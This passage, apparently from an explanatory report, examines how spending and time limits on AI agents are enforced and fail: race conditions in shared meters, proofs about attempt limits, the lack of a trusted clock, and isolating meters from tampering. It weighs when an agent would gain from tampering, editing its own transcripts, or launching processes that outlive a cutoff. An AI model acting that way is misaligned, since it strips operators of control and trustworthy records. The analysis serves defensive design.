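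None of the eight causes is an agent deliberately changing its meter, limit or enforcer. This is weak evidence that such changes were rare, because the categories describe how costs grew rather than the agent's intent. A user who complains about an unexpected bill may also not know that the agent raised a limit. But the budgets in the catalogue failed in many ordinary ways, and keeping agents away from the meter would prevent few of these failures.

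A meter can fail when several agents share it. Suppose $10 remains and two agents each request an $8 call. If both read the balance before either call is deducted, both calls go ahead and the total is $16. In Khan's test of this fault, an uncoordinated counter exceeded its cap in all 30 runs. Three versions that coordinated the agents properly never did, including a counter with a lock that lets only one agent update the balance at a time.

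Khan's own tool reserves the highest likely cost before each call and blocks the call if the balance is too low. This avoids a final call that goes over budget, which could happen if the tool checked the balance only after each call. By default, though, the tool reserves about four to six times the actual cost, and it can't reliably predict the cost of models that bill for hidden reasoning.

### What can be proved about a time limit

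A limit can be out of an agent's reach and still not be enforced. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, found this fault in their own software after they had proved that its runs would end and had finished evaluating it. The software runs an agent repeatedly until a separate check accepts the work or the budget runs out. The agent is not allowed to edit the check, and its claim to have finished has no effect on the result.

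Their main result about time uses three quantities. W is the time limit that the operator declares. The agent keeps a part of it, r, for writing a handoff note, and r must be less than half of W. G is the time limit for the check. They prove that:

- no attempt begins after W − r;
- no attempt continues past W − r;
- the agent's total working time, including the note, is at most W;
- the whole run takes at most W + G.

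With a one-hour limit and six minutes for the note, the agent must stop its main work after 54 minutes. The note has to fit within the hour so that the operator can tell from the declared limit how long the agent might take. The check gets extra time because an interrupted check gives no verdict. By default the software gives the check as much time as the agent, so the whole run could take two hours.

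The second guarantee did not hold for software they had already released. All 69 of its task files specified a time limit, which the software validated, displayed and recorded. But it compared the limit with the elapsed time only before each attempt, so it did not stop an attempt that ran too long. One task with a 120-second limit ran for more than 300 seconds, until an unrelated default setting ended it.

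The tests had missed this because they used a demonstration program that finished in about 0.4 seconds. Because nothing enforced the limit, nobody had noticed that it was also too low in 65 of the files. Those files allowed 60 seconds for ten attempts, but when Bhardwaj and colleagues timed real agents, a typical attempt took 48 seconds, so there was time for one at most.

Their repair introduced another error. The proof requires r to be less than half of W, but the new code allowed r to be exactly half whenever W was an even number of seconds. A test accepted the wrong value because its author had copied the rule from the code instead of the proof. Bhardwaj and colleagues now recommend asking, for every declared limit, which test would fail if someone deleted the code that enforces it.

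They also prove a limit on the number of attempts. In a project with several stages, a failure at a late stage may send work back to an earlier one, which then gets its full number of attempts again. If the stages have m₁, m₂, … attempts and the whole project allows R returns, then

total attempts ≤ (R + 1) × (m₁ + m₂ + …)

Three stages with four attempts each and two permitted returns can therefore use at most 36 attempts. The proof requires a single count of returns for the whole project. If each stage had its own count, two stages could send work back to each other indefinitely because each would appear to have returns left. The software reads the project-wide count from a saved log, since a count held in memory would reset to zero after a crash.

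These results don't limit how much money an agent spends per minute. They also assume that the software matches the proof, which it repeatedly failed to do. If a limit stops only new attempts, an agent could gain a lot by making its current attempt longer, without changing any part of the budget.

### A clock the agent can't set

Setting the system clock back by forty minutes would not extend a run if the enforcer used a monotonic clock, which only counts forwards and which the agent can't reset. The proof in *Bounded Loops* assumes a clock that never goes backwards.

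In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked in current coding agents for equivalents of 116 standard operating-system mechanisms and found no trusted clock. An agent learns the date only as text, from its instructions or from a tool. Operating systems, by contrast, have long been able to give programs a clock that those programs can't change.

Li and colleagues then tested how much this matters with three coding agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. A false date in a note affected none of 30 runs, because the agents checked the computer's clock. But when a tool gave a false time, the agents accepted it in all 15 runs. The missing clock is therefore a danger in fewer cases than it might seem, although an agent that can't run commands may have no other source to check.

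In the experiment, someone deceived an agent about the time, rather than the agent deceiving its operator. A false date wouldn't affect Inspect's clock limit, because an outside enforcer with its own clock doesn't rely on the model's estimate of the time. It could affect a limit that the agent has to enforce itself, such as an instruction to stop at five o'clock. Li and colleagues recommend that the software around the model supply the time and do any check that depends on it.

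They judge such checks by three older criteria from computer security. Every relevant action must go through the check, the program it controls must be unable to alter it, and the check must be simple enough to verify. An instruction such as "stop after two hours" fails all three. Inspect's clock limit does much better because it compares two numbers outside the sandbox. The working-time limit does worse on the first criterion because the meter doesn't count some of the work.

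### How long can isolation last?

Everitt and colleagues don't expect isolation or encryption to protect a reward process indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences. They therefore try to remove the agent's reason to tamper. For a hard cutoff, however, the available ways of doing that are incomplete or have drawbacks, so it matters how well isolation can protect the meter.

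Isolation doesn't have to be perfect to deter an agent that weighs the time a tampering attempt takes against what it could gain. In the worked example with a one-hour cutoff, a six-minute attempt was worth making if it had more than about a 7% chance of success. But if an attempt takes only six seconds, a chance of about 1 in 870 is enough. A barrier that only makes success unlikely may therefore not deter an agent whose attempts take little time.

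Detection helps more. Suppose an outside monitor notices every attempt, and each attempt loses the agent 5 points even if it succeeds. For tampering to be worthwhile, the agent then needs a 10% chance of success with a one-hour cutoff and an 80% chance with a four-hour cutoff. This works only if the agent cares about the loss and can't alter the record of its attempts. Li and colleagues found that coding agents keep their transcripts in files that their own tools can modify, so those transcripts shouldn't be an operator's only record.

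A token counter is also easier to isolate than the reward processes that worry Everitt and colleagues. Their concern begins with how complex it is to judge whether an agent has completed a real task. The judge has to examine the agent's work or its effects on the world, which gives the agent many ways to influence the judgement. The company that provides the model can count tokens without examining the work, because it generates them on its own machines. It can also refuse the next request when the budget runs out, and the agent can't choose another action without another reply from the model.

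For developers who use a single provider, Khan recommends a cap enforced on the provider's servers, which the developer's own code can't bypass. To tamper with it, an agent would have to defeat a separate company's security, which is much harder than editing a file in its workspace. A very capable agent might still succeed, so this doesn't refute Everitt and colleagues.

The argument is weaker for agents that start other processes. A coding agent can use a few hundred tokens to start a program that runs all night, and cutting off the model won't stop that program. The operator also needs limits on machine time, memory and storage, with an enforcer that can shut down the whole sandbox from outside. *Ring-0 by Default* reports that a coding tool may indicate that it has stopped a task while the underlying process continues, so the enforcer should check the machine itself. If the agent can start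 further agents, their use has to count towards the same total. One provider's cap won't cover this if the agents use models from several companies.

Isolation is hardest when the agent administers its own infrastructure. An agent that manages a company's cloud account might have permission to raise the spending cap, rent more machines and run a freely available model on them. No outside provider would then count its tokens, although the rented machines would still appear on a bill. The company could control billing and shutdown from a separate account that the agent can't use, and give the agent a fixed allowance.

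That would protect the allowance, but an agent whose job includes buying computing capacity will sometimes have a good reason to ask for more. A person, or a separate model that approves extra spending, must then decide whether the work justifies it. That decision depends on the agent's work and its account of what remains to be done, so the agent could still influence the outcome even if it can't change the counter.
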